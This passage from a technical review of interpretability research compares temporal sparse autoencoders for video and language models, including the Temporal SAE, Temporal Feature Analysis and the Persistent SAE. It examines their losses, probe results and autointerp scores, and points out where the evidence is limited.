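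Camera motion is a further problem because the loss pairs patches at the same position in successive frames, as if they showed the same thing. DINOv2's patches are 14 pixels wide, so if a camera pan shifts the image by 14 pixels between frames, every pairing is off by one patch. Most videos in Something-Something-v2 are shot with a still camera. Kinetics-400 has more camera motion, which may explain why the temporal loss helped less there. Even with a fixed camera, a moving hand leaves its patch, and the loss matches the hand with whatever was behind it. Features that encode a patch's position or the static background would satisfy the loss more easily than features that follow the hand.

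### Object changes in V-JEPA 2

Tjitrahardja studied V-JEPA 2, which has a different temporal objective. It learns to predict the features of hidden video regions. The dataset was 5,000 eight-second clips from Ego4D, half of which show an object changing state, for example in shape or texture. The training and test clips came from different videos. Tjitrahardja trained a standard SAE with 16,384 features, 32 of them active per patch, on the frozen model's activations.

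A linear probe then predicted whether a clip contained a state change. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random clip with a change above a random clip without one, was 0.751 with SAE features and 0.702 with the original activations. Balanced accuracy was 0.682 with SAE features and 0.654 with the original activations. These gains come from a single split of the data. The SAE probe also had 16 times as many inputs and was trained differently, so the sparse features may not be responsible for the improvement.

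To find features worth inspecting, Tjitrahardja compared each feature's activity near the annotated start of the state change with its activity in the rest of the clip. Of the ten features with the largest increase, five received tentative descriptions, such as a hand repositioning an object it holds, and five remained ambiguous. Each description is based on five clips, chosen because a state change occurred and the feature peaked close to it. Hands often handle objects at such moments, so a broad description like "nearby object manipulation" might fit many features equally well. Including clips in which the feature peaked at other times would have tested the descriptions more strictly.

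The features were also poor indicators of when the change began. The strongest rank correlation between any feature's time of peak activity and the annotated start was 0.15. Tjitrahardja concludes that the features respond more to visible arrangements of hands and objects than to a particular time in the clip. An image model might represent such arrangements just as well, but the study has no static control. Its only baseline is V-JEPA 2's original activations, so it can't show that training on video made these features available.

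### How far the scores can be trusted

Human judgments give the monosemanticity score some support. In the user study by Pach and colleagues, participants usually picked the higher-scoring of two features as more focused. But the study compared individual features, and the score may not rank whole dictionaries as well.

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested this with 27 combinations of SAE type, image model and dataset. They also adapted the autointerp score to images. A captioning model describes each cell of a four-by-four grid, and a language model uses the captions and a feature's activations to guess what the feature represents. The language model then predicts the feature's activations in other images from their captions. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

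Autointerp and monosemanticity scores did not rise and fall together. The SAE with the highest autointerp score (0.43) had a monosemanticity score of 0.001, while the one with the lowest (0.02) had a monosemanticity score of 0.058. Neither score correlated strongly with reconstruction or sparsity.

The adapted autointerp score is limited because captions omit much of what an image shows. Shuffling the captions reduced the score from 0.35 to about zero, so it does depend on their content. In a small survey, its values correlated with those from human participants at 0.62, but the confidence interval ran from 0.13 to 0.87 and the survey covered only two features. Many of the SAEs were also far from sparse. In one of the three types, about half of all features were active at once, compared with about 1% in the video dictionaries of Dokme and Vishwanath. The disagreement between the scores might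 be smaller for sparser SAEs.

Random baselines help in interpreting monosemanticity scores. Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, calculated a similar score for SAEs on two models of satellite data, AlphaEarth and Tessera. For AlphaEarth, a feature equally active everywhere would score 0.262. SAEs with random decoder directions averaged 0.437, and trained SAEs scored between 0.463 and 0.472. The random directions thus achieved 83–87% of the trained SAEs' gain over the uniform feature. For Tessera, they achieved 64–66%.

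The trained SAEs still score higher on average than every random one, so the score detects some learned structure. But much of the score comes simply from the features being sparse. Benson and colleagues recommend reporting both reference values with every score. Dokme and Vishwanath tested a random decoder on reconstruction and action recognition but not on monosemanticity, so it's hard to judge how large the drop from 0.359 to 0.321 in their steadiest dictionary is.

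Inspecting examples by eye has the same problem. Korznikov and colleagues looked at images that activated rarely used features, comparing SAEs trained on CLIP with SAEs whose weights were entirely random. Some trained features in layers 3 and 9 were clearly easier to name, but many in layers 5 and 7 were still ambiguous. A similar comparison on V-JEPA 2 would show whether the descriptions of its features depend on a trained dictionary.

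Testing the effect of training the video model requires a different control, in which the model has random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tried this with language models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They found that SAEs on untrained models often had autointerp scores similar to those on trained ones. Dokme and Vishwanath's comparison lacks this control, so even a reliable difference between VideoMAE and DINOv2 could partly reflect their architectures.

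## Matching the features of neighbouring tokens in language models

The contrastive loss that Dokme and Vishwanath applied to video comes from work on text. A patch of video may show a different object in the next frame, but neighbouring tokens nearly always belong to the same passage and share its topic. Bhalla and colleagues use this fact in their Temporal SAE, a dictionary trained on a finished language model.

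### Slow meaning and fast syntax

To support their complaint about token-specific features, Bhalla and colleagues searched a public Matryoshka SAE with more than 32,000 features and found over 50 whose descriptions mention the word "the". These are a tiny share of the dictionary, so they illustrate the complaint but don't show how common token-specific features are. Bhalla and colleagues think such features are more likely to come from the way dictionaries are usually trained than from language models representing little beyond surface patterns.

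They model a speaker who chooses each token using the preceding tokens and two sets of hidden variables. The high-level variables $h_t$ cover things like meaning and intent, and the low-level variables $l_t$ cover details of the particular word, such as its grammatical gender. The language model's activation is $x_t = g(h_t, l_t)$, where $g$ is invertible. They then make two assumptions:

- **Temporal consistency:** $h_t \approx h_{t'}$ for any two tokens in the same sequence.
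- **Hierarchy:** $h_t$ alone is enough to reconstruct $x_t$ up to a small error, and $l_t$ supplies the rest.

How slowly a feature changes is only an approximate guide to how meaningful it is. Some formal properties, such as the past tense or the layout of a list, last for a whole passage, so a method that sorts features by speed would put them with the high-level features. It would put a person whom the text mentions only once with the low-level ones. The paper also has no identifiability theorem, unlike the work on nonlinear ICA, so a feature could mix several slow variables even if both assumptions hold.

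### One pair of tokens

Training uses pairs of adjacent tokens and shuffles the pairs, so that each batch of $N$ pairs comes from many texts. Let $f(x_t)$ be all the feature activations for a token and $z_t$ those in the high-level block, which consists of the first $h$ features (20% of the dictionary). The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big( \big\|x_t^{(i)} - W_{dec}^{0:h} z_t^{(i)} - b_{dec}\big\|^2 + \big\|x_t^{(i)} - W_{dec} f(x_t^{(i)}) - b_{dec}\big\|^2 \Big) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{contr},$$

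$$\mathcal{L}_{contr} = -\frac1N \sum_{i} \log \frac{e^{s(z_t^{(i)},\, z_{t-1}^{(i)})}}{\sum_j e^{s(z_t^{(i)},\, z_{t-1}^{(j)})}} \;-\; \frac1N \sum_{i} \log \frac{e^{s(z_t^{(i)},\, z_{t-1}^{(i)})}}{\sum_j e^{s(z_t^{(j)},\, z_{t-1}^{(i)})}} .$$

The two squared errors are the Matryoshka loss for two blocks. The contrastive part is InfoNCE in both directions, with cosine similarity $s$ and weight $\alpha = 1$.

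Suppose a batch contains three pairs: "recessive allele" from a genetics question, "chopped onion" from a recipe and "team won" from a match report. Early in training, the high-level block might represent topic (with activation 2), type of text (1) and part of speech (2). For "allele", the active features are then genetics, exam question and noun. The network has to pick its true predecessor from three candidates:

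| Candidate | Features shared with "allele" | Similarity | Similarity without part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| "recessive" (true partner) | genetics, exam question | 0.56 | 1 |
| "chopped" | none | 0 | 0 |
| "team" | noun | 0.44 | 0 |

The true partner gets a probability of 0.41, which gives a loss of 0.90. If the part-of-speech features move to the low-level block, the probability rises to 0.58 and the loss falls to 0.55. Making the high-level features the same for every text would raise the loss to 1.10, because all three candidates would then have a similarity of 1.

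The full reconstruction still has to reflect that "allele" is a noun, so the low-level features encode that information instead. But the first squared error counteracts this separation by training the high-level block to reconstruct the whole activation, including the part of speech. As a result, the high-level block keeps some syntax.

Feature activations are never negative, so the similarities lie between 0 and 1, and the formula has no temperature to magnify them. The most similar decoy is therefore pushed away at most $e \approx 2.7$ times as strongly as the least similar one. Bhalla and colleagues derive a linear approximation for this case, in which each direction of the loss is, apart from constants, the average similarity of all pairs in the batch minus the average similarity of true partners. Minimising the loss favours features that neighbouring tokens share and tokens from different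 texts do not, whether those features reflect the topic or something else that a passage's tokens have in common.

### Probes for topic, passage and part of speech

Bhalla and colleagues trained Temporal, Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs on layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The Matryoshka SAE had the same 20% split, so the comparison includes the nested baseline that the video experiments lacked.

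They tested the features on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. Each token had three labels: the subject of the question (for topic), the question it came from (for passage), and its part of speech (for syntax). Probes predicted each label from 1, 5, 10 or 20 selected features, or from all the features.

The Temporal SAE clearly beat both baselines on topic and passage and lost little or nothing on part of speech. The pattern held for both language models and for two other text collections, Wikipedia and FineFineWeb. This is the best evidence that the method changes the information a few features can convey.

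Meaning and syntax are only partly separated. When Bhalla and colleagues probed the two blocks separately, the high-level block was better for topic and passage, but both blocks carried about the same amount of syntactic information. In the Matryoshka SAE, the first block held nearly all the information of every kind. The contrastive loss therefore seems to make the low-level block specialise in a useful way without removing syntax from the high-level block.

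In two-dimensional plots of the activations, tokens also clustered by subject. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) includes a similar plot for a retrained Temporal SAE, which shows only limited separation of five subjects. These plots depend on the settings and the sample, so the probes are better evidence.

### Steadier features with the same explanation scores

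The next table gives the standard measures. Smoothness is the largest change in a feature's activation between neighbouring tokens, divided by the change in the model's activation at that step and averaged over the active features. Lower values mean steadier features.

| Model | Dictionary | Variance explained | Smoothness, all features | First block | Second block | Autointerp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
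| Pythia-160M | Temporal | 0.94 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.81 |
| Pythia-160M | Matryoshka | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 0.95 | 0.13 | – | – | 0.85 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Temporal | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.83 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Matryoshka | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.83 |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 0.76 | 0.13 | – | – | 0.83 |

The temporal loss barely worsens reconstruction and hardly changes how steady the dictionary is as a whole. High-level features become steadier and low-level features less steady, as one would expect if the loss mainly sorts features into two groups.

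The Temporal SAE does not raise autointerp scores. Its shortfalls of 0.02 and 0.04 on Pythia exceed the scoring noise that Chanin measured but could still come from the training seed. Luo and colleagues retrained all three dictionaries on the same layers and scored them with a different language model, and the Temporal SAE again had no advantage. On Pythia it scored 0.87, compared with 0.87 for Matryoshka and 0.91 for BatchTopK. On Gemma it scored 0.85, compared with 0.89 for Matryoshka and 0.87 for BatchTopK. Two laboratories have therefore found that the method does not make features more interpretable by the most common measure.

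The contrastive loss applies only to the high-level features, which make up a fifth of the total, so an improvement of 0.05 in their score would raise the overall score by just 0.01. But Luo and colleagues also scored the two blocks separately, and the high-level features did no better than the low-level ones (0.87 against 0.89 on Pythia, 0.85 against 0.86 on Gemma).

A better explanation is that the probes and the autointerp score measure different things. Suppose two dictionaries each have a feature that people would describe as "genetics". The feature fires on 5 of the last 20 tokens of every genetics question in the first dictionary and on 18 in the second, and it fires nowhere else in either. The description is equally good at predicting which passages activate each feature, so the autointerp scores are the same. But a probe that labels individual tokens using only this feature, tested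 on equal numbers of genetics and other tokens, is right 62.5% of the time with the first dictionary and 95% with the second. Some of the gain in topic probing may therefore come directly from steadier firing.

Topic features can also be harder to describe precisely than word features. Luo and colleagues developed a different dictionary that learns how long each feature should persist. Its most persistent features had lower autointerp scores than its short-lived ones, 0.84 against 0.93 on Pythia and 0.79 against 0.89 on Gemma. The short-lived features responded to phrases like "U.S. Pat. No.", which a description can capture completely, whereas a description of a persistent feature, such as "scientific concepts", might fit dozens of features that respond to different texts. Luo and colleagues therefore argue that scoring features one at a time, by the tokens on which they fire, is a poor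 way to evaluate persistent features. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that people would understand these features better under a fairer test.

The temporal loss doesn't seem to prevent absorption, in which a general feature fails to fire because a more specific one fires instead, as in the example of the female-name feature and "Lily". On an absorption benchmark, the Temporal SAE had an average rate of 0.24 and the Matryoshka SAE 0.22. The Temporal SAE also split concepts over slightly more features (2.19 against 1.96), although the paper's text describes it as having fewer. Both differences are small compared with the variation in the results.

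### What the contrastive loss adds

Bhalla and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time on Pythia. The table shows how the accuracy of probes with five features differed from that of the normal Temporal SAE:

| Change | Topic | Passage | Part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner is a random earlier token, fewer than 25 tokens back | −0.02 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
| High-level block has 50% of the features | +0.02 | +0.09 | −0.08 |
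| High-level block has 10% of the features | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Squared-difference penalty instead of the contrastive loss | −0.07 | −0.10 | +0.01 |

The version labelled "No Contrastive" in the last row still has a temporal objective, which penalises $\|z_t - z_{t-1}\|^2$, much like slow feature analysis without the variance constraint. Surprisingly, its high-level features were less steady than the normal ones, with a smoothness score 0.07 higher. The comparison is good evidence that decoys matter, since penalising change without them gave worse results for both topic and passage.

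The first row is the most informative. If the loss mainly taught features to track the topic, a more distant partner should improve topic accuracy, because two tokens 20 words apart share less syntax but usually have the same topic. Topic accuracy barely changed. The features instead got better at identifying which question a token came from, while losing information about its part of speech. Enlarging the high-level block had a similar effect.

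The loss probably rewards recognising the passage in part, though this is only an inference from these results. The decoys come from other texts, so any property that sets a passage apart helps to identify the true partner, just as a fixed background does in video. These properties include the topic, but also an unusual name, the author's style and the formatting. The language model also computes two neighbouring activations from almost the same preceding text, so they share many such details. In *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the Temporal SAE was the best of the token-level dictionaries tested at finding another part of the same document, which fits this reading.

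Features that recognise a topic are more useful for interpretability than features that recognise a specific passage. A feature for one genetics exam question is of little help with the next, whereas a genetics feature applies to both. Pairing tokens from different texts on the same subject would reward features for the topic without rewarding features for the passage. But someone would have to find such texts, so the method would lose the advantage of needing no labels.

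### Features that fire at scattered positions

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, question the assumption behind the loss. They observe that conceptual features in ordinary SAEs often fire at scattered positions in a text and needn't be strong on adjacent tokens. If so, a loss that matches neighbours could miss such features or force them into an unnatural pattern. They don't measure how common this scattered firing is, but they cite evidence that language models concentrate information at certain tokens. For instance, the activation at a full stop contains a summary of the preceding sentence.

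One reply is that the assumption is about the language model, which may still represent a topic at a token where the dictionary has no active feature for it. An ordinary SAE has about 20 active features per token, so it may drop "genetics" where other features reduce the error more.

Luo and colleagues provide a way to check this. For feature $j$ with decoder direction $d_j$, let $p_j^{(t)} = d_j^\top x_t$ measure how far the activation at token $t$ points in that direction. Their persistence measure is

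$$R_j(\tau) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[p_j^{(t+\tau)} \mid f_j^{(t)} > 0\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[p_j^{(t)}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[p_j^{(t)} \mid f_j^{(t)} > 0\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[p_j^{(t)}\big]} .$$

It is 1 if the signal $\tau$ tokens after the feature fires is as strong as when the feature fired, and 0 if the signal has returned to its average. In natural documents, the median for ordinary SAE features was still clearly above zero after 512 tokens. In sequences made of sentences from different documents, it fell to about zero much sooner. The model's activations therefore keep some of the signal for a long time, whether or not the feature fires again.

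This supports Bhalla and colleagues' assumption about the model, but other results from the same study support Der and colleagues' observation about features. In the dictionary that learns how long features persist, the more persistent features fired disproportionately at punctuation and conjunctions. Their activations also changed more between neighbouring tokens than those of ordinary dictionaries (0.21 on Pythia and 0.26 on Gemma, against 0.14 to 0.15 for the Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs). Scale may explain part of this difference, because this dictionary adds only a fraction of each activation to a feature's running value, and that fraction is smallest for the most persistent features.

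A topic can thus change slowly even when the features representing it fire on scattered tokens. The information persists in the model, but a dictionary can represent it efficiently with occasional bursts of firing. The Temporal SAE gives up some of that efficiency for steadier features, which suit a reader who wants to know what a passage is about. They may be less useful for tracing a computation, since steady firing could hide the positions where the model gathers its information.

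The fixed split also may not capture persistence reliably. In the retrained Temporal SAE, the high-level features were steadier than the low-level ones on Gemma, as in the original, but less steady on Pythia (0.18 against 0.11). The persistence measure didn't clearly separate the two blocks on either model. The implementation or the random seed could be the cause, but a feature's place in the high-level block isn't enough reason to assume it is slow.

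### Steering and preference data

Bhalla and colleagues also tested whether the features are useful for steering. They raised one feature of Gemma-2-2B at a time, at nine strengths from 10 to 15,000, and let the model continue a text. Llama-3.3-70B graded each continuation from 0 to 3 for presence of the concept and for coherence. Averaged over 30 features, the Temporal SAE offered a better trade-off between presence and coherence than their own Matryoshka SAE and the best public one for the same model.

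The difference was easiest to see at high steering strengths. With a feature for medical case reports, the Temporal SAE still produced a readable report about a 42-year-old smoker at a strength where the Matryoshka SAE produced a long string of digits. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that steering keeps a feature active throughout a text, as temporal features normally are, but a feature for a particular word tends to make the model repeat that word.

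The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the researchers matched the features by hand, and the grader judged each dictionary against its own descriptions. The paper acknowledges that the public dictionary's descriptions were more specific, which made it harder for that dictionary to succeed. Some were also poor matches, such as "the state of Ohio" for a feature about Colorado. Second, judging by the feature numbers, about three quarters of the Temporal SAE's features came from its first block, compared with about half of the Matryoshka SAE's. Some of the advantage may therefore come from choosing more general features.

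The high-level block also contains at least one word-level feature. The list of steering features includes one described as "words related to Colorado or colon", which seems to follow spelling more than meaning.

The second application used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which people chose the better of two chatbot replies. In 1,000 pairs from the harmlessness part of the dataset, Bhalla and colleagues looked for features that were more active in rejected replies than in chosen ones. The Temporal SAE's list included "crime and malicious activities" and "violent or aggressive behavior descriptions". The Matryoshka SAE's list included "specific bicycle components", which has no obvious connection to harm.

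Some of the Temporal SAE's other features, such as "legal and formal language" and "transition words and phrases", seemed irrelevant at first, but they led Bhalla and colleagues to a bias in the data. Rejected replies averaged 49 tokens and chosen ones 38, apparently because people often preferred a short, unhelpful reply to a long, harmful one. A model trained on these choices might learn to prefer short replies for the wrong reason.

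This is a realistic example of what people want from interpretable features, although comparing the lengths would have revealed the same bias. The case study relies on the researchers' reading of two lists of descriptions, without a blind comparison. The list also includes some unhelpful entries. The feature with the largest difference was described as "varied text concepts", and another in the top 15 was "the word the", the kind of feature the method was meant to make less prominent.

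### Reasoning features during reinforcement learning

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) used a Temporal SAE to study how a language model changes as it learns to solve maths problems by trial and error. It trained the SAE on layer 16 of a model that had completed this training, then froze the SAE and applied it to checkpoints from other training runs, which makes it possible to follow the same feature across checkpoints.

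The runs differed in the difficulty of their problems, which were easy if the model solved them in all eight attempts, hard if it failed in all eight, and medium otherwise. To find features related to reasoning, the study scored each feature by how strongly and broadly it fired on a fixed list of reasoning words compared with other tokens. It then counted the features whose scores rose in only one kind of run, finding 5 for easy problems, 4 for medium ones and 35 for hard ones. Yet training on hard problems was the least effective. It often weakened existing reasoning features and strengthened superficial ones, such as those for the letters that name points in geometry.

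The study also used the features as a training signal. Training gave more weight to tokens that preceded large changes in the reasoning features, and used the features to rank answers when all attempts received the same reward. The average score on five maths benchmarks was 38.4, compared with 36.7 for ordinary training on all the problems. About three quarters of this gain came from AIME 2024, where the improvement amounts to two more correct answers out of 30. The main comparison doesn't include a version guided by an ordinary SAE, so the gain can't be attributed to the temporal loss.

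Selecting features by a list of words is also a poor fit for Temporal SAEs, which are meant to capture more than individual words. When Wang and colleagues removed cue words such as "wait" from passages in which the reasoning backtracks, a Temporal SAE detected fewer than 5% of the passages. Features that appear to track reasoning may therefore mostly track the words that usually accompany it.

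## Separating what context predicts from what a token adds

The Temporal SAE compares neighbouring tokens during training, but once trained, it encodes each token separately. Two other methods let a token's features depend on the tokens before it. Temporal Feature Analysis predicts part of each activation from earlier ones, and the Persistent SAE gives every feature a memory. Both respond to the criticism that ordinary SAEs don't account for how strongly a language model's activations depend on context.

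### The independence prior

Lubana and colleagues make this complaint precise by reading the SAE loss as a statement about probabilities. For a text with activations $x_t$ and feature activations $f_t$, the loss is, leaving out the biases,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big( \|x_t - W f_t\|^2 + \lambda \|f_t\|_1 \Big).$$

Suppose we want the most probable features given the activations. By Bayes' rule, we then minimise two terms: the negative log-probability of the activations given the features, and the negative log of the prior, which describes what we expect of the features before seeing any activations. With Gaussian noise, the squared error is the first term. The sparsity penalty must then be the second, which gives the prior

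$$P(f_1, \dots, f_T) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T} e^{-\lambda \|f_t\|_1} .$$

The sum over tokens has become a product, so the prior treats the tokens as independent. A genetics feature is therefore no more likely to be active after ten tokens about genetics than after ten about football. The prior is also the same at every position, so the expected number of active features doesn't change as the text goes on. Lubana and colleagues derive similar priors for TopK and BatchTopK SAEs.

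Real activations are very different. Lubana and colleagues took activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B at one position in many texts and approximated each by the best linear combination of the earlier activations in the same text. With 500 tokens of context, these combinations explained up to 80% of the variance. Activations at later positions also spread over more directions.

The method uses the current activation to choose the best combination of earlier ones, so the 80% measures how well earlier activations can reconstruct the current one, not how well they can predict it. Some of the fit is also expected by chance, because Gemma's activations have 2,304 coordinates, and 500 random directions would capture about 22% of the variance of vectors with no preferred direction. When Lubana and colleagues trained a module to rebuild activations from context alone, it explained 29–40% of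 the variance, depending on the kind of text.

They take the growing spread as a sign that later tokens contain more concepts. Their measure is $1/\mathrm{tr}(C^2)$, where $C$ is the average of $xx^\top$ over texts and $x$ is a text's activation, scaled to length 1. If the activations were split evenly among 100 perpendicular directions, the measure would be 100, even though a single feature could describe each activation. A larger spread may therefore mean only that texts become more different from one another as they go on.

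### How much follows from the prior

An encoder with this prior can still produce correlated features, because it computes them from $x_t$, which is similar at neighbouring tokens. The proof doesn't account for the encoder. The loss doesn't encourage persistence, but the penalty doesn't discourage it, since one feature that is active for 20 tokens adds the same penalty as 20 features that are each equally active for one token.

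Luo and colleagues tested how much temporal information ordinary SAEs miss. They took a trained SAE's reconstruction of a token and added the features from an earlier token, each multiplied by a learned weight. With features from the immediately preceding token, this removed 0.89% of a BatchTopK SAE's remaining error on Pythia-160M and about 0.40% on Gemma-2-2B. Features from unrelated texts didn't help. Ordinary SAEs therefore leave some temporal information unused, but this simple correction recovers very little of it.

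The prior may do more harm through the limit on active features. Lubana and colleagues prove that if the activations near some point vary in more than $K$ directions, an SAE with $K$ active features and low error must use different sets of features for nearby activations. If they vary in 30 directions, for example, any fixed set of 20 features misses at least ten of them. A gradual change in the text could then look like a sudden swap of features. The proof concerns activations near a single point, so the spread across texts can't show how often this happens. An earlier version of their paper reports that reconstruction quality declines over the course of a text, which is more direct evidence that the limit can be too tight.

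### Temporal Feature Analysis

Temporal Feature Analysis divides each activation into a predictable part and a novel part:

1. Encode the current and all earlier activations with the dictionary, without limiting the number of active features.
2. Use an attention layer to compare the current token's code with the earlier codes and take a weighted average of the earlier ones. This average is the predictable code $p_t$.
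3. Subtract the predictable part $W p_t$ from the activation $x_t$.
4. Encode the remainder with an ordinary TopK or BatchTopK encoder. This gives the sparse novel code $n_t$.
5. Reconstruct the activation as $W(p_t + n_t)$, and train all the parts together to reduce the squared error.

For example, suppose an activation has one coordinate for the topic and one for the current word. The two previous activations are $(4, 1)$ and $(4, -1)$, and the current one is $(4, 3)$. Averaging the previous two gives $(4, 0)$, which leaves $(0, 3)$ for the novel code. If only one feature may be active, an ordinary SAE with a feature for each coordinate would keep the topic and lose the word. Temporal Feature Analysis gets the topic from context and can use its one feature for the word.

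The conference version by Lubana and colleagues calls this method "Temporal SAE", but it has little in common with the Temporal SAE of Bhalla and colleagues. This method has no contrastive loss. It also uses "predictable" loosely, since the current activation helps choose the weights of the average.

On Gemma-2-2B, Temporal Feature Analysis explains 73% of the variance for stories, 79% for web text and 75% for code, about the same as a BatchTopK SAE. When Luo and colleagues trained both methods themselves, Temporal Feature Analysis explained 62% and BatchTopK 73%. They used about half as many training tokens, which may have held back Temporal Feature Analysis because it is the larger model. At their dictionary size, its attention layer alone has about 1.07 billion parameters, compared with 75 million for the whole standard SAE.

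The predictable part makes up 74–81% of the reconstruction's length but alone explains only 11–17% of the variance, while the novel part alone explains 64–66%. Variance excludes anything that is the same for all tokens, so much of the predictable part is probably nearly constant across tokens. Lubana and colleagues say that the predictable part's share of about 80% agrees with the earlier 80%, but this compares a share of length with a share of variance.

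### Tests on stories, sentences, grids and conversations

To check whether the two codes separate slow from fast information, Lubana and colleagues split the activations for each story into low and high frequencies. They then used centred kernel alignment to compare each code with both parts:

| Code | Similarity to slow part | Similarity to fast part |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SAEs | 0.35–0.37 | 0.54 |
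| Novel code | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Predictable code | 0.75 | 0.18 |

The separation is clear, but the standard SAEs also capture a good part of the slow signal, as expected if their independence prior is only a weak constraint.

For the story test, GPT-5 wrote 50 short stories with abrupt changes of scene and divided them into events. The predictable codes of two tokens were much more similar when the tokens came from the same event than when they came from different events. Tokens' novel codes and standard SAE codes showed little similarity even within events. When Lubana and colleagues clustered the tokens of a story, the predictable code grouped them by event, while a standard SAE grouped repetitions of words such as "and".

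In a three-dimensional plot of one story, the predictable code also followed a smooth path, much like the straightened paths that prediction produces in other models. An average over many earlier tokens changes slowly whatever it contains, so the smoothness is partly built in. The code's alignment with events is more informative, because a plain running average would blur the boundaries between them. Comparing the code with such an average would have shown how much the learned attention contributes.

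Lubana and colleagues also compared 50 sentences like "The old man the boat", in which "man" turns out to be the verb, with unambiguous versions such as "The sailors man the boat". The similarities between subject, verb and object were almost the same for both versions in the predictable code, but differed considerably in the other codes. They conclude that the predictable code captures the correct reading. However, the language model processes "man" before it has seen "the boat", so the code for that word can at best be consistent with both readings. A code that responds only weakly to individual words would also change little when "old" is replaced with "sailors".

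The only causal test used a smaller version of the hidden word grid that Hosseini and colleagues studied. Gemma received a random walk over nine words on a three-by-three grid, and a plot of the predictable codes reproduced the grid. Lubana and colleagues then replaced the predictable part of the model's final activation with the version for another word, to see whether the model would predict that word's neighbours. This worked for only four of the nine words, so the predictable code has some connection to what the model does. An edit based on the novel code also worked for two of those four, while edits based on standard SAEs had essentially no effect.

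In conversations with a chatbot, the predictable code separated the user's tokens from the assistant's, even though the dictionary was trained on a model that had not been tuned for chat. The analysis covered the first 350 tokens of 1,000 conversations, and most of these contained only one exchange in that span. The user's tokens therefore nearly always came first, so a code that changed only with position would also partly separate the speakers.

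### Reading a dense code

Most of these results come from similarity maps and plots of the whole predictable code, so they don't provide a list of features to read. In the version that Luo and colleagues trained on Gemma, about 3,700 of the 16,384 entries were non-zero at each token. Keeping only the 20 largest contributions lowered the variance explained from 62% to 29%. The predictable code is simpler in that it varies mainly in 20 to 30 directions within a text, compared with about 400 for the novel code. But these directions can combine many dictionary entries, and Lubana and colleagues don't name the directions.

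The readable features come from the novel code, which works like an ordinary SAE. Lubana and colleagues show examples of features for optimism, manipulation, universities and slang, but report no autointerp scores. Luo and colleagues measured autointerp scores of 0.74 on Pythia and 0.78 on Gemma, compared with 0.91 and 0.87 for BatchTopK. In their version, separating out the predictable part made the remaining features harder to describe.

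The separation can also fail during training. The novel code learns faster at first, and the predictable code normally becomes dominant later. In some runs, the novel code then became dominant again and the predictable code contributed almost nothing. This was rare with Gemma but frequent with Llama, until Lubana and colleagues replaced TopK with BatchTopK. In a Llama layer about 81% of the way through the model, the predictable code never became dominant. They suggest that deep layers discard context no longer needed to predict the next token, so an ordinary SAE may suit those layers better. They acknowledge that their method assumes independence over time for the novel code, though not for the predictable code.

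### A memory for each feature

The Persistent SAE of Luo and colleagues keeps a single list of features and gives each one its own memory. An ordinary BatchTopK encoder computes the momentary activation $a_j^{(t)}$ of feature $j$ at token $t$. The decoder then uses a running state instead of this activation:

$$h_j^{(t)} = r_j\, h_j^{(t-1)} + (1 - r_j)\, a_j^{(t)} .$$

The persistence rate $r_j$ is the share of its old state that feature $j$ keeps at each step. Training adjusts this rate together with the encoder and decoder to improve reconstruction, with no extra loss term to encourage slowness. The objective is still temporal because shuffling the tokens would change the states and therefore the loss.

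The table shows two features over five tokens, both starting from a state of zero. The first feature has a momentary activation of 10 at the first token and zero afterwards, while the second has a momentary activation of 10 at every token.

| Token | Single activation, rate 0.1 | Single activation, rate 0.9 | Constant activation, rate 0.1 | Constant activation, rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
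| 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 9.9 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 9.99 | 2.71 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.73 | 10.0 | 3.44 |
| 5 | 0.0009 | 0.66 | 10.0 | 4.10 |

With a rate of 0.1, the state closely follows the momentary activation. In a slow feature, with a rate of 0.9, one activation has a small but lasting effect, and the state becomes large only if the feature keeps firing over several tokens.

The Persistent SAE explains 93% of the variance on Pythia and 73% on Gemma, compared with 94% and 73% for BatchTopK. Its states have about 500 non-zero entries per token, mostly small remnants of earlier activations. When the decoder is limited to the 20 largest entries, the Persistent SAE explains 92.1% and 68.9%, slightly less than BatchTopK's 92.9% and 71.7%.

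The overall autointerp score is no better than that of ordinary SAEs (0.86 on Pythia and 0.85 on Gemma), and the slowest 1% of features score lower than the fast ones. These scores apply to the momentary activations. Luo and colleagues didn't score the states, which are the smoother signals that the decoder uses, so there is no comparable measure of how well people could understand them.

### Finding the current subject

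The states of the slow features help identify the subject of a text. Luo and colleagues joined exam questions from different subjects and trained linear probes to predict the subject at each token. The table gives AUCs for Gemma, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the averaged versions, they smoothed the features of an already trained BatchTopK SAE with the same formula.

| Features and order of selection | Variance explained | AUC, 0.5% of features | AUC, 10% | AUC, all |
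|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, random | 73% | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK averaged at rate 0.9, random | 25% | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| BatchTopK averaged at learned rates, slowest first | 73% | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Persistent SAE, random | 73% | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
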